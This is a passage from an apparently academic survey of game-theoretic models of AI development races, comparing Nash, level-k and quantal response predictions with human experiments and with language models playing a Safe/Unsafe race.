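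Friedman and Mauersberger (2022), in *Quantal Response Equilibrium with Symmetry*, examine how much such results depend on the logit formula. They allow any noise that makes better actions more likely and treats the players and the action labels alike. When their conditions for a unique selection hold, every such form of noise selects the risk-dominant equilibrium. Otherwise, the equilibrium reached from random choice may depend on the shape of the noise. The lopsided race above does not meet those conditions, so its unsafe prediction relies on the logit form, unlike the 0.660 threshold for identical labs.

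## How people and language models play that race

In the race just solved, quantal response and level-k reasoning both predict a large shift towards safety when the maximum private risk rises from 60% to 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han ran the race with paid participants at maximum risks of 10%, 60% and 90%, and found no such shift.

### What people did

Of the 471 people who signed up for the experiment, 340 finished, and each played one race against an anonymous rival. In every round, the two players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time, then saw each other's move, earnings, progress and accumulated risk. A winner's chance of a setback was the maximum risk times the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe. A winner who chose Unsafe in half the rounds under a 90% maximum therefore had a 45% chance of losing everything. The stakes were small, since the 100-point prize was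 worth £2.

Before collecting data, the researchers registered two main hypotheses. They expected people to play Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and they expected attitude to risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, to predict how often each person played Unsafe. The data supported neither hypothesis. From the second round on, people chose Unsafe 55.8% of the time on average at 60% maximum risk and 56.4% at 90%, and those who had picked riskier gambles chose it no more often than the others.

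The 10% condition came later, after many people had opened with Unsafe and then responded to their rival. The original model did not predict this behavior, and a revised model implied a clearer contrast at low risk. Unsafe play averaged 64.0% in the new condition, significantly more than in either of the other conditions. But this group played months after the others, and 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% condition. In regressions that control for nationality, the risk level has no significant effect.

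Their other findings are exploratory, meaning they chose the analysis after seeing the data. The regressions cover 2,888 decisions by 338 people. The strongest pattern is that people respond to their rival's last move. If the rival has just played Unsafe, the odds of an Unsafe choice are about 2.4 times as high, which would raise a 50% chance to about 70%. People who opened with Unsafe also played it somewhat more later, though this link is only marginally significant in the fullest regression. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026) refitted that regression on the public data and got nearly identical coefficients.

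The preregistered version of the regression gives each pair of players its own baseline. This cuts the coefficient on the rival's last move from 0.64 to 0.28, and the result just misses significance (p = 0.057). Some of the apparent response to the rival may therefore reflect pairs in which both players liked to race. Fernández Domingos and Han also warn against a causal reading, because each move depends on the whole history before it.

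The effect of falling behind, which gives the paper its title, is weaker still. When both players have just played Safe, each extra step of lead lowers the log-odds of Unsafe by 0.30 (p = 0.048). Leaving out the first-round choice raises the p-value to 0.113. After a player's own Unsafe move against a Safe rival, the coefficients sum to +0.17 (−0.30 + 0.47), so the player in front is, if anything, more likely to keep racing.

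### Why the predictions fail

The next table compares the observed rates of Unsafe play with the predictions for labs that choose one policy for the whole race. The predictions are new calculations from the payoffs in the previous section.

| | 10% risk | 60% risk | 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, from round 2 | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| Logit QRE, λ = 0.05 | 94% | 62% | 11% |
| Logit QRE, λ = 0.01 | 63% | 52% | 44% |
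| Level 1 and above, naive rival tosses one coin | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Level 1 and above, naive rival tosses a coin every round | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Cognitive hierarchy, τ = 1.5, one coin | 89% | 89% | 11% |

Level-k does worst. With one anchor it predicts a complete reversal between 60% and 90%. With the other it correctly predicts no change, but it also predicts that everyone chooses Unsafe. A cognitive hierarchy with the second anchor could match the 56%, but only if about 88% of people were level 0, choosing between the two actions with equal probability.

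The simplest way to fit quantal response to the observed rates is to assume very low precision. The QRE condition then gives λ = 0.011 at 10% risk and 0.031 at 60%. At λ = 0.01, a person picks an option worth 10 points more (20 pence) only 52.5% of the time, which may be understandable for 20 pence. At 90% risk, no λ fits. Safe earns more points there unless the rival is at least 97% likely to race, so every QRE has Unsafe either below 50% or above 97%. Chance probably doesn't explain the observed 56%, because the reported effect sizes imply a standard deviation of about 24 percentage points between people, which puts the 56% within four or five percentage points of the true average.

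People may instead have used conditional strategies, which the two-policy game leaves out. The rival's last move could hardly matter to someone who had chosen a policy for the whole race. Modellers had some reason to ignore such strategies, since Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, found that adding one to a similar race did not change the outcome. Fernández Domingos and Han add two, one that opens Safe and then copies the rival's last move and one that opens Unsafe and then copies. They estimated the resulting payoffs by simulation, but exact averages over the random length of the race are also possible. At 90% risk, the payoffs to the row policy are:

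| | Always Safe | Always Unsafe | Safe, then copy | Unsafe, then copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Always Safe** | 59 | 5.4 | 59 | 8.6 |
| **Always Unsafe** | 12.2 | 6.8 | 11.8 | 6.8 |
| **Safe, then copy** | 59 | 16.6 | 59 | 22.4 |
| **Unsafe, then copy** | 97.4 | 6.8 | 46.6 | 6.8 |

The 97.4 in the bottom row is an example of how these figures are calculated. A player who opens Unsafe against an always-Safe rival earns 2.4 in the first round, an average of 1 in each of the other eight, and the prize of 100, for a total of 110.4. One Unsafe round in a race of w rounds carries a setback risk of 0.9/w, which, averaged over all race lengths, lowers the expected payoff by 13 points to 97.4. When the two copying policies meet, they take turns playing Unsafe, so they tie if the number of rounds is even, and the one that opened Unsafe wins by half a step if it is odd.

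Solving the logit condition over all four policies at λ = 0.05 gives 26% always Safe, 6% always Unsafe, 34% "Safe, then copy" and 34% "Unsafe, then copy". When these policies play one another, 33% of moves from round 2 on are Unsafe, three times the share in the two-policy game. At 10% and 60% risk, the shares are 92% and 60%. At λ = 0.01 the three shares, from lowest to highest risk, are 62%, 52% and 46%, which is close to the data except at the highest risk. There the predicted share is 50% at λ = 0 and lower at every higher λ, because players abandon "always Unsafe" faster than they take up "Unsafe, then copy". So conditional play explains part of the gap. A different set of policies might explain more, but choosing one raises the problem of the arbitrary action list again.

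Misjudged risk could explain the rest. Participants knew their own risk, since they passed a comprehension test and saw the figure on screen every round, but they may have underweighted it. If λ is 0.011, as the 10% condition suggests, the two-policy game matches the other two conditions only if people treated a maximum of 60% as 44% and a maximum of 90% as 42%. That is a large distortion in the 90% condition, and it would be strange for people to treat the higher risk as slightly smaller.

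The payoffs may also leave out people's enjoyment of moving fast or being in front. Adding a fixed bonus of 24 points for Unsafe, with λ = 0.0074, gives 64%, 56% and 50%. This is the closest fit of all, but it uses two free parameters to fit three averages, and nobody has measured such a bonus. The data can't distinguish between these explanations, and several may be true at once.

### Why imitation strength is not precision

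Fernández Domingos and Han account for their data with another kind of noise. Their evolutionary model has a population of players, each using one of the four policies. From time to time a player using policy B compares payoffs with a player using policy A, and switches to A with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−β(f_A − f_B))),

where f_A and f_B are the two average payoffs and β is the intensity of selection. With a small probability μ, the mutation rate, the player instead adopts a policy at random. The model's prediction is the long-run average of Unsafe play in the population.

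Pham and colleagues report that at their reference values of β = 2 and μ = 0.02, small payoff differences decide almost every comparison, and the model predicts Unsafe rates of 99.2%, 98.0% and 1.9%. The reference model therefore fails at 90% risk just as badly as level-k does, even though it includes conditional strategies. The best fit has μ = 0.05 and β = 0.01, so a player copies someone earning 10 points more only 52.5% of the time. This version reproduces the general pattern, including the small difference between the two higher risks.

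The test is weak, though, because the researchers set the mutation rate by hand and fitted β to three medians, one of them from a condition they had added because the model predicted a contrast there. High mutation also doesn't always explain noisy behaviour well. *Evolution and the ultimatum game* found that raising the mutation rate in simulations of a bargaining game made them match human play less closely.

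It is tempting to read β = 0.01 as a λ of 0.01, since the two formulas have the same shape and a λ of about that size fits the 10% condition. They measure different things. Take two policies, one of which always earns 10 points more. With λ = 0.01, a player chooses the better one 52.5% of the time. With β = 0.01, a single act of copying is equally noisy, but small advantages build up as players copy one another again and again. In a population of 100 with very rare mutations, the better policy is exp(0.01 × 10 × 99), or about 20,000, times as likely to take over from the worse one as the reverse, so it prevails more than 99.9% of the time. With μ = 0.05, mutation holds it back. Its share x settles roughly where the gain from copying equals the loss from mutation,

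0.95 × x(1 − x) × tanh(0.05) = 0.05 × (x − 0.5),

which gives x = 0.70. The same 0.01 and the same 10 points thus produce 52.5%, 70% or nearly 100%, depending on the model. The last two figures also depend on μ, which has no counterpart in a QRE.

The difference is even clearer at zero. A player with λ = 0 picks among all the actions at random. *Evolution of a theory of mind* explains that when β = 0, copying still happens half the time but payoffs no longer affect it. Without mutation, the population then drifts until everyone shares one policy. Imitators also can't copy a policy that nobody uses, while a logit player evaluates every option using a correct belief about the rival. *Diversity enables the jump towards cooperation for the Traveler's Dilemma* (2022) found a similar mismatch between two learning models, whose noise parameters have the same interpretation but affect play differently.

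The Greek letter alone does not identify the parameter. *The Tragedy of the AI Commons* (2020) uses λ for the strength of imitation, and *Endogenous Barriers to Learning* (2023) uses β for QRE precision. Both parameters depend on the units of payoff. *Fixation times in evolutionary games under weak selection* (2008) shows that multiplying every payoff by some factor has the same effect as multiplying β by that factor.

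There is also little reason to think the participants were imitating anyone in the model's sense, because each met one rival in one race and had no population of finished races to learn from. *The future of theoretical evolutionary game theory* notes that some theorists, citing experiments, think human imitation works quite differently from the models. The fitted β is probably best treated as a summary of how scattered the choices were.

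### Language models in the same race

Pham and colleagues had seven language models play the same race against copies of themselves. Over the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22%, Claude Opus 5 33% and GPT-5.4-nano 54%, while three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%. People chose it 56% of the time over the same rounds. For five of the models, Pham and colleagues also report rates for the whole race, based on 20 players for each model at each risk level.

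| Unsafe play | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | GPT-5.4-nano | GPT-5-nano |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% risk | 100% | 100% | 83.8% | 57.7% | 12.3% |
| 60% risk | 80.1% | 72.3% | 70.8% | 49.6% | 15.1% |
| 90% risk | 69.9% | 53.9% | 62.6% | 56.7% | 14.5% |

No value of λ in the two-policy game fits any of these five language models. GPT-5-nano mostly chooses Safe at 10% risk, even though Unsafe scores at least 50 points more whatever the rival does. The other four choose Unsafe more than half the time at 90% risk, where the game also failed to fit people's choices. Gemini 3 Flash is only just above half, which could be chance.

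Claude Opus 5 is the exception to this noise. It raced on essentially every decision at 10% risk and almost never at 90%. Its overall rate was a third, so it probably mostly played Safe at 60% too. Level-k reasoning with a Safe anchor produces exactly this pattern, but so does a rule of thumb such as "race only if the risk is small", which involves no reasoning about the rival.

The models' sequences of moves differ from people's even where the averages are close. Pham and colleagues grouped 420 model and 340 human sequences by their first five rounds and found eleven common patterns. People produced all eleven, but 95% of GPT-5-nano's sequences followed just three. Every Opus 5 sequence followed one of two patterns, both of which begin with each side playing Safe. GPT-5.4-nano's average is close to the human one, but about half of its sequences matched none of the eleven patterns.

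The best predictor of a player's next move varied. For people, the rival's last move carried 48% of the predictive weight, and for Sonnet 5 it carried 51%. The gap in progress mattered most for GPT-5-nano, and the risk level mattered most for two of the Gemini models. Both copies of Opus 5 followed the risk level, so the rival's last move strongly predicted the next one because it reflected the risk, not because Opus 5 was responding to its rival.

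The researchers tested whether a model that returns a valid move has understood the game by putting 685 questions to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a smaller model that was not one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97.4% of the time and always found the right payoff for a single round. But it worked out the current state of the race from the moves so far in only 37.0% of cases, updated the state correctly after a new move in 22.2%, and calculated expected payoffs correctly in 16.7%.

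Changing how the game was presented, without changing the game itself, also changed how the models played. A card listing the payoffs and risks of each move raised Qwen's Unsafe rate from 52.0% to 60.8%, although the confidence intervals overlap. When the letters P and Q replaced the words Safe and Unsafe, the story around the game affected choices only when P meant Safe. In another test, a sentence in the prompt describing the company's executive as more or less willing to take risks moved the Unsafe rate by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among people, measured attitude to risk was almost uncorrelated with racing.

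For these reasons, Pham and colleagues call their findings exploratory and limit them to the models, prompts and settings they tested. They don't present the models as substitutes for human participants, or infer that a model reasons as people do when both show the same association. This caution matters even more when estimating λ. A model that loses track of the score will often choose the worse action. The fitted λ would then be low, suggesting weak sensitivity to payoffs, even though the model may be responding quite sharply to the wrong payoffs.

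## The Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman race re-solved

Labs in the race above could only be Safe or Unsafe. When safety is a matter of degree, a team can cut its precautions just enough to get in front, and its rival can respond with a slightly larger cut. In Nash equilibrium, this undercutting continues until neither team gains by cutting further. Level-k teams reason through only a few of these steps, so they may stay far from that point, and the noise in quantal response may also stop the undercutting early.

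*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out the standard model of this kind. It appeared as a technical report three years before the journal version.

### The race and its published solution

Each of n teams has a capability c, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and μ. Each team chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. The winner's project succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, so the risk of disaster then depends only on the winner's safety level.

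A team gets 1 if its own project succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e is the enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Dropping all precautions adds one point to a team's score whatever μ is, so when μ is high, capability matters more than skipping precautions.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues argue that this is close to the real situation in AI research, since teams know their resources but not how hard the problem is. If all teams choose the same s, each wins with probability 1/n. A team that lowers s by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth se to it, so it gains εse/μ. But it also makes its own victories riskier, which costs ε/n. The two balance when

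s = μ/(ne),

or at s = 1 if that number is above 1.

If all capabilities are public, the result depends on the leader's lead over the second team, Δ. To overtake a leader with safety s, the second team must lower its own safety to just under s − Δ, which is also roughly its payoff from winning. Its payoff from losing is (1 − e)s, so it has no reason to overtake if (1 − e)s is at least s − Δ, which means s is at most Δ/e. The leader therefore chooses Δ/e, or 1 if its lead is larger than e. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) generalises the model, and in its limiting case the second team chooses 1 − e times the leader's safety. This makes the scores equal, and the leader wins the tie.

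In an intermediate case, each team knows only its own capability x. The Nash safety level is then x/(en − e + 1), again capped at 1, so weak teams take the most risk.

Armstrong and colleagues conclude from these solutions that lower enmity and a higher μ always reduce the risk. More teams increase it, except in the intermediate case when μ is high, where a larger field makes a weak and reckless winner less likely. Their surprising result is that teams are always safest when nobody knows anything. They add that private knowledge is safer than public knowledge at maximum enmity, although their formulas give the same risk for both until μ exceeds 1.

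For two teams with e = μ = 1, the Nash safety level is 0.50 without information. With public capabilities it is Δ, which averages 0.33. The results below use these values of e and μ unless stated otherwise. All the level-k and quantal response results are new calculations from the published payoffs.

### A few steps from the anchor

Armstrong and colleagues suggest that real teams might reach the equilibrium gradually, with each reducing its safety a little in response to the others, then a little more. In level-k reasoning, the teams work through a version of this process mentally and stop early.

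In a race between two teams without information, a team that expects its rival to choose safety t expects to win with probability 1 − (1 − t + s)²/2 if it chooses s below t, and (1 − s + t)²/2 if it chooses s above t. At e = 1 losing is worth nothing, so the team maximises s times this probability.

Start from a level-0 anchor that is fully safe, t = 1. The payoff is s(1 − s²/2), whose slope is 1 − 1.5s², so level 1 chooses √(2/3), or 0.82. For any t above one-half, the same calculation gives the reply

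s = [√((1 − t)² + 6) − 2(1 − t)]/3,

and putting in 0.82 gives 0.70 for level 2. From a reckless anchor, t = 0, level 1 maximises s(1 − s)²/2 and chooses one-third. For t up to one-half, the reply is (1 + t)/3.

| Level-0 anchor | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Nash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully safe (1) | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Reckless (0) | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.50 |

With level-1 teams, the chance of disaster is 18% if the anchor is safe and 67% if it is reckless. Each extra level of reasoning moves that chance toward the Nash equilibrium value, raising it in the top row (safe anchor) and lowering it in the bottom row (reckless anchor). The Nash prediction is therefore too high if the anchor is safe and too low if it is reckless, and more sophisticated teams do not always race harder.

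A uniform anchor, where the rival's safety is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, gives 0.59 at level 1. An anchor fixed at the midpoint gives 0.50 at every level, which matches the Nash equilibrium even though the players don't use equilibrium reasoning.

### More teams and more enmity

Adding teams makes the outcome less safe under every anchor tried here. If a team's n − 1 rivals are all fully safe and it cuts its own safety by g, it wins with probability g + (1 − gⁿ)/n. With n = 5, its payoff is highest at g = 0.39, so it chooses a safety level of 0.61. If its rivals are all reckless, a team with safety level s wins with probability (1 − s)ⁿ/n and chooses s = 1/(n + 1).

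| | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Level 1, safe anchor | 0.82 | 0.61 |
| Level 1, uniform anchor | 0.59 | 0.33 |
| Level 1, reckless anchor | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Random choice, average safety of the winner | 0.38 | 0.26 |

At level 3 the drop is from 0.62 to 0.30 with a safe anchor and from 0.48 to 0.20 with a reckless one. The last row shows that the result holds even when teams choose at random instead of responding to incentives. Teams that happen to be careless are more likely to win, and a race with more teams has more of them.

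This only works if the anchor stays the same. Two teams that consider each other reckless choose 0.33, while five that consider each other careful choose 0.61. Merging five friendly laboratories into two hostile blocs could therefore make things worse, even though the published model, which uses a single value of e, predicts that having fewer teams helps.

The effect of enmity is less robust. Halving e to 0.5 raises Nash safety from 0.50 to 1, and level 1 with a safe anchor also rises to 1. But with a reckless anchor, a level-1 team chooses 0.33 at any enmity, because enmity only matters if the rival can win without causing a disaster, and this team expects that it can't. At level 2, the team expects its rival to choose some safety, so enmity matters again, and halving e raises the team's choice from 0.44 to 0.56.

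This is relevant to the proposal that AI firms pledge to give away part of any enormous profits. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* shows that in this model such a pledge affects safety only by reducing the effective enmity, since the winner's prize is smaller and the losers share some of the benefit. Level-1 firms with a reckless anchor would not respond to the pledge unless they first came to believe that a rival's victory could turn out well.

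### Undercutting when capabilities are public

In this case, both teams know both capabilities and the anchor is safe. The team with the higher score always wins, so neither needs to beat its rival by more than the smallest possible step. The next table shows a leader who is ahead by 0.3, with a step of 0.01.

| Level of both teams | Leader's safety | Laggard's safety | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
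| 1 | 1.00 | 0.69 | Laggard |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.69 | Leader |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.67 | Laggard |
| 4 | 0.96 | 0.67 | Leader |

A level-1 leader expects the laggard to be fully safe, so it expects to win while staying fully safe itself. A level-1 laggard also expects a fully safe leader, so it gives up 0.3 of safety to draw level and another 0.01 to get ahead. When both are level-1, the laggard wins at a safety level of 0.69. A level-2 leader expects this choice and needs to cut its own safety by only two steps of 0.01 to stay ahead. A level-2 laggard still expects a fully safe leader and repeats the level-1 choice, so the level-2 leader wins at 0.98. A level-3 laggard expects the leader's two-step cut and undercuts it, and so on.

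In equilibrium, the leader chooses a safety of 0.3 and the laggard chooses 0. The leader lowers its safety by only 0.01 per level of reasoning on average, so reaching equilibrium would take about 70 levels. Most people in experiments use only one or two.

The next table averages over all possible leads, with very small steps and a safe anchor. It also includes the intermediate case, where a level-1 team with capability x chooses (1 + x)/2, and a coin toss settles ties.

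| Winner's average safety | No information | Own capability only | Public capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Level 1 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Level 2 | 0.70 | 0.67 | nearly 1 |
| Level 3 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.67 |

At level 1, public information is still more dangerous than no information, as Armstrong and colleagues found. At level 2 public information is safer by a wide margin, and at level 3 it is safer by a narrower one. In a mixture of level 1 and level 2 teams, public information becomes the safer condition once about a third of the teams are at level 2.

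This happens because teams without information don't know who is ahead, so each gives up a substantial amount of safety to improve its odds. A leader that knows its lead can defend against the move it expects by giving up almost no safety, so it wins almost perfectly safely, provided it has guessed the laggard's move correctly. The result depends on that guess and, heavily, on how small the steps are. If overtaking takes a clear margin, for example because nobody can measure scores precisely, the leader has to give up more safety each time. The reversal at level 3 disappears once the step exceeds about 0.016, while the one at level 2 survives up to about 0.15. With a step of 0.1, the level-3 winner's average safety is only 0.45.

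Luck in the race has a similar effect. Emery-Xu and colleagues replace the rule that the highest score always wins with a probability that depends on the gap between the scores:

probability that i wins = exp(m·kᵢ) / [exp(m·kᵢ) + exp(m·kⱼ)],

where k is capability minus safety and m is the decisiveness of the race. At m = 0 the winner is random, and as m grows the rule of Armstrong and colleagues returns. With m = 10 and a lead of one-third, a level-2 leader can no longer rely on two tiny steps. It chooses 0.68, the laggard chooses 0.52, and the winner's average safety is 0.66 rather than nearly 1.

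Emery-Xu and colleagues solve for Nash equilibrium and find that luck changes the effect of information there too. In their main numerical example, with μ = 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, public capabilities are riskier than private ones only when m is above about 6. Below that, teams that learn they are far apart have less reason to compete, and this outweighs the danger from teams that learn they are close. They still find that complete ignorance is at least as safe as knowing only your own capability. The level-1 result contradicts this, but only by 0.83 to 0.82.

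The anchor matters at least as much as the step. With public information and a reckless anchor, a level-1 leader expects the laggard to choose 0, so the leader chooses a safety level just under its lead and wins. The laggard can't win at any positive safety level. If it therefore stays at 0, every higher reasoning level repeats these choices, and the winner's average safety is 0.33, the same as in Nash equilibrium. Without information, the winner's average safety is 0.33, 0.44 and 0.48 at reasoning levels 1 to 3. So public information makes no difference at level 1 and is more dangerous after that, as in the published result.

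With a uniform anchor, a level-1 leader chooses safety (1 + Δ)/2 and a level-1 laggard chooses (1 − Δ)/2, so their scores tie for every lead Δ. The winner's average safety is 0.67 if the leader wins ties and 0.50 if a coin decides them, compared with 0.59 without information.

Restricting the teams' choices can also reverse the information result, even in Nash equilibrium. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a recent model of countries racing towards superintelligence, gives governments only two options, a full pause at s = 1 or a race at s = 0.85, on the grounds that governments decide in this all-or-nothing way. Suppose the two teams here had only those options. Without information, both would choose 0.85. With public capabilities, a laggard could gain from racing only if the lead were under 0.15, which happens 28% of the time. Otherwise, the leader could choose 1 and still win. The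 winner's average safety would be 0.96. This holds in Nash equilibrium and at levels 1 to 3 with a safe anchor. The published result arises because close rivals can push each other's safety down to zero, which a floor of 0.85 prevents.

None of these information conditions covers a team that is confident but wrong about its rival's capability. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe such a case from the 1950s, when the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union might have hundreds of intercontinental missiles by 1959. When the United States learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 of these missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Level-k reasoning, as used here, allows a team to be wrong about its rival's strategy but not about its rival's capability.

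### Why noisy teams keep some safety when they are tied

The worst case in the published model is two equally capable teams that know they are equal. If enmity is above zero, each team gains by choosing slightly less safety than the other, so the only Nash equilibrium is zero safety, where disaster is certain.

But zero safety is a strange choice, because a team that wins with it gets nothing. It is a best response only if the rival also chooses exactly zero, and then every choice is worth nothing. If the rival might have kept some safety, a team does better to keep a little itself, because it might still win.

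In a quantal response equilibrium there is always such a chance. Let f(s) be how often a team chooses each safety level and G(s) the probability that its rival's level is above s. At e = 1 a team that chooses s wins with probability G(s) and earns s·G(s) on average, so the logit condition is

f(s) = C·exp(λ·s·G(s)),

where the constant C makes the probabilities add up to 1. At s = 0 the exponent is zero for every λ. It is also zero at s = 1, where the team practically never wins. The Nash choice is thus one of the two least likely choices for any finite precision above zero, and the most likely ones lie in between.

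Solving this step by step from s = 0, and adjusting C until G reaches zero at s = 1, gives C of about 0.27 at λ = 10 and 0.06 at λ = 50. The results are:

| λ (a successful win is worth 1) | Average safety chosen | Average safety of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| 50 | 0.23 | 0.15 |
| Nash | 0 | 0 |

At λ = 50, a team choosing between two options that differ by a tenth of the prize picks the better one more than 99% of the time. It still chooses a safety level of around 0.13 more often than any other, because the stakes shrink along with the safety level. Undercutting a rival from a safety level of 0.9 is worth up to 0.9, but from 0.05 it is worth at most 0.05, which is small enough for noise in the team's choices to obscure. The incentive to undercut never disappears, and the remaining safety reduces the chance of disaster only modestly, from certainty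 to 85%.

Enmity has a much bigger effect on these noisy teams. For general e, the payoff from choosing s rises with s at the rate G(s) − e·s·f(s). The first term is the gain from being safer in the races the team wins, and the second is the loss from winning fewer races. Lowering e from 1 to 0.1 shrinks the second term by nine-tenths and, at λ = 50, raises the winner's average safety from 0.15 to about 0.85, although Nash safety is zero in both cases. For closely matched rivals, quantal response equilibrium therefore gives a strong reason to reduce enmity even if it can't be eliminated, while Nash equilibrium gives a reason only if it can.

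The λ in these results is different from Emery-Xu and colleagues' m, although the formulas look almost the same. Their m controls how much luck affects who wins, and the teams still respond exactly. Tied teams keep some safety in that model too. Setting the gain from a small cut in safety equal to its cost gives s = 2/(em), or 0.2 at m = 10 and e = 1. A race with a lot of luck is much safer than a race between erratic teams, because cutting corners stops helping and both teams become fully safe as m falls to zero, whereas teams choose at random as λ falls to zero.

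Noise also weakens the published warning that public information about capabilities makes the race more dangerous. When teams choose at random, they ignore what they know, so the winner's average safety is 0.38 whether capabilities are public or unknown. For small λ, each unit of λ adds about 0.023 to that average with public capabilities and about 0.017 without information, so public information is slightly safer. At high λ it is more dangerous, because the average approaches 0.33 with public capabilities and 0.50 without information. The values of λ that fitted people's choices at the two lower risk levels in the race experiment correspond to roughly 1 to 3 on this scale. At λ = 1 the two averages differ by less than 0.01, so public information makes almost no difference to safety when players are that noisy.

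### Evidence from the traveller's dilemma

No experiment has tested this race, but economists have studied a game similar to its tied case, the traveller's dilemma, for decades. Two players each name a claim between a lower and an upper bound. Both receive the lower of the two claims, but the player who made it also gets a bonus R, and the other pays a penalty R. Each player wants to claim slightly less than the other, so the only Nash equilibrium is for both to claim the minimum. As Vecon Lab's *Traveler's Dilemma Game* (2025) points out, this prediction doesn't depend on the size of R.

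People's claims do change with R. In *Anomalous Behavior in a Traveler's Dilemma?*, Capra, Goeree and colleagues (1999) found that claims were far above the minimum when R was low and close to it when R was high. *Stochastic game theory* (Goeree and Holt, 1999) reports that the average claim was 186 with R = 10 and near 80 with R = 50, although the Nash claim was 80 throughout. The pattern also appears when people play only once. *A Model of Human Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* cites an experiment in which players could claim from 180 to 300. About 80% chose 290 or more in one treatment, and about 80% chose the Nash claim of 180 in another with a larger penalty. Expertise doesn't seem to help people reach the equilibrium. In another version of the game, 38 of 45 game theorists claimed between 90 and 100, near the top of the range.

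Tied teams in the race are in much the same position as players in the traveller's dilemma. If the lower safety level is s, the winner gets s and the loser gets (1 − e)s. Enmity, e, corresponds to R, and the quantal response result above follows the same pattern as the experimental data, with choices near the top when e is small and near the bottom when it is large. The experiments therefore give some support to the idea that noise stops undercutting when the penalty for losing is small. They give less support to the claim that fully hostile teams would keep some safety, because that result depends on the penalty shrinking as safety falls, whereas the penalty in the traveller's dilemma is the same at every claim.

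Level-k reasoning with an anchor at the top explains the high claims but not the effect of the penalty R, because a level-k player claims k less than the maximum whatever R is. With a uniform anchor, the predicted claims fall as R rises, but there is direct evidence against that anchor.

Tong and David Freeman had 60 people play 30 rounds of the game without feedback (Tong 2020, *Three Essays in Behavioural and Experimental Economics*). The bounds changed from round to round, so different anchors predicted different claims. A third of the players reasoned strategically for a limited number of steps. Of these 20 people, 11 started from the top of the range, 8 from the middle, and only 1 from uniform random play. Another 27% played the Nash claim, but the experiment could not show whether they reasoned their way to it or just liked the lowest number. The remaining 40% showed no sign of strategic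 reasoning, and most of them chose the top or the middle.

For the race, this makes the uniform anchor the least plausible one, even though it is the usual default. The top of the range corresponds to the safe anchor and the middle to 0.50. Without information, these give 0.82 and 0.50 respectively at level 1, so level-1 teams like Tong's strategic players would be at least as safe as the equilibrium predicts. Extending this to AI developers is a big step, though. The highest claim in the traveller's dilemma is attractive because it is the largest sum available, and total safety may not stand out to a developer in the same way. A developer that has watched its rivals cut corners for years could easily anchor on no safety instead.

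Tong's data also count against quantal response equilibrium, which best described only one of the 60 players. It predicts a smooth spread of claims, with the most common one below the maximum, but 21% of all claims were exactly at the maximum, 19% exactly at the minimum and 6% exactly in the middle. The equilibrium may predict the average effect of a penalty correctly but be wrong about almost every individual. That is a bigger problem for a race between two teams than for an average over many players, because the race's outcome depends on what those two teams do.

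## Safety set by the least careful of several developers

In the Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman race, only the winner's safety level matters, because the losers never finish building anything. If several developers each build a powerful system, any one of those systems could cause the disaster, so the risk to everyone depends on the least careful developer. A developer that takes more care than the least careful one gives something up without making anyone safer.

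### Equal recklessness in Polborn's model

Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, builds a race on this idea. Each of N developers chooses x, how loosely it restricts its technology. The chance of a catastrophe, F, depends only on the highest x that anyone chooses. If there is no catastrophe, the developers compete for a prize, and developer i wins with probability xᵢ^α divided by the sum of everyone's x^α. The parameter α measures how much a stronger technology helps. A catastrophe is worth −1 to every developer, surviving without the prize is worth 0, and winning is worth π, so the expected payoff is

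[1 − F(highest x)] × (chance of winning) × π − F(highest x).

In any pure-strategy equilibrium, all developers choose the same x, even if some value the prize more than others. Otherwise, a developer with tighter restrictions than the loosest one could relax them and improve its chance of winning without adding risk. Whether a common level is an equilibrium depends only on the developer that values winning most, since it has the strongest reason to relax its restrictions further.

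Several common levels can be equilibria at once. Dropping all restrictions is always one of them, because restraint by a single developer would achieve nothing. To find the others, take Polborn's worked example, in which risk rises in proportion to x and π is 0.1. Let r be the risk at the common level. No developer gains from a small loosening if

r/(1 − r) ≥ [(N − 1)/N²] × απ/(1 + π/N).

With two developers and α = 3, the right-hand side is 0.071, so r must be at least 6.7%. The condition also holds at every higher r, and with two developers it rules out large deviations as well. If dropping all restrictions carried a 50% risk, every common level with a risk between 6.7% and 50% would be an equilibrium. Each developer's payoff would be −0.02 at the safest of these and −0.475 at the most dangerous. The developers therefore agree on which equilibrium is best, but Nash equilibrium doesn't determine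 whether they will reach it. Polborn cites Jack Hirshleifer's argument that the best equilibrium is the natural one to coordinate on in games like this, and adds that only the best would remain if developers moved one after another.

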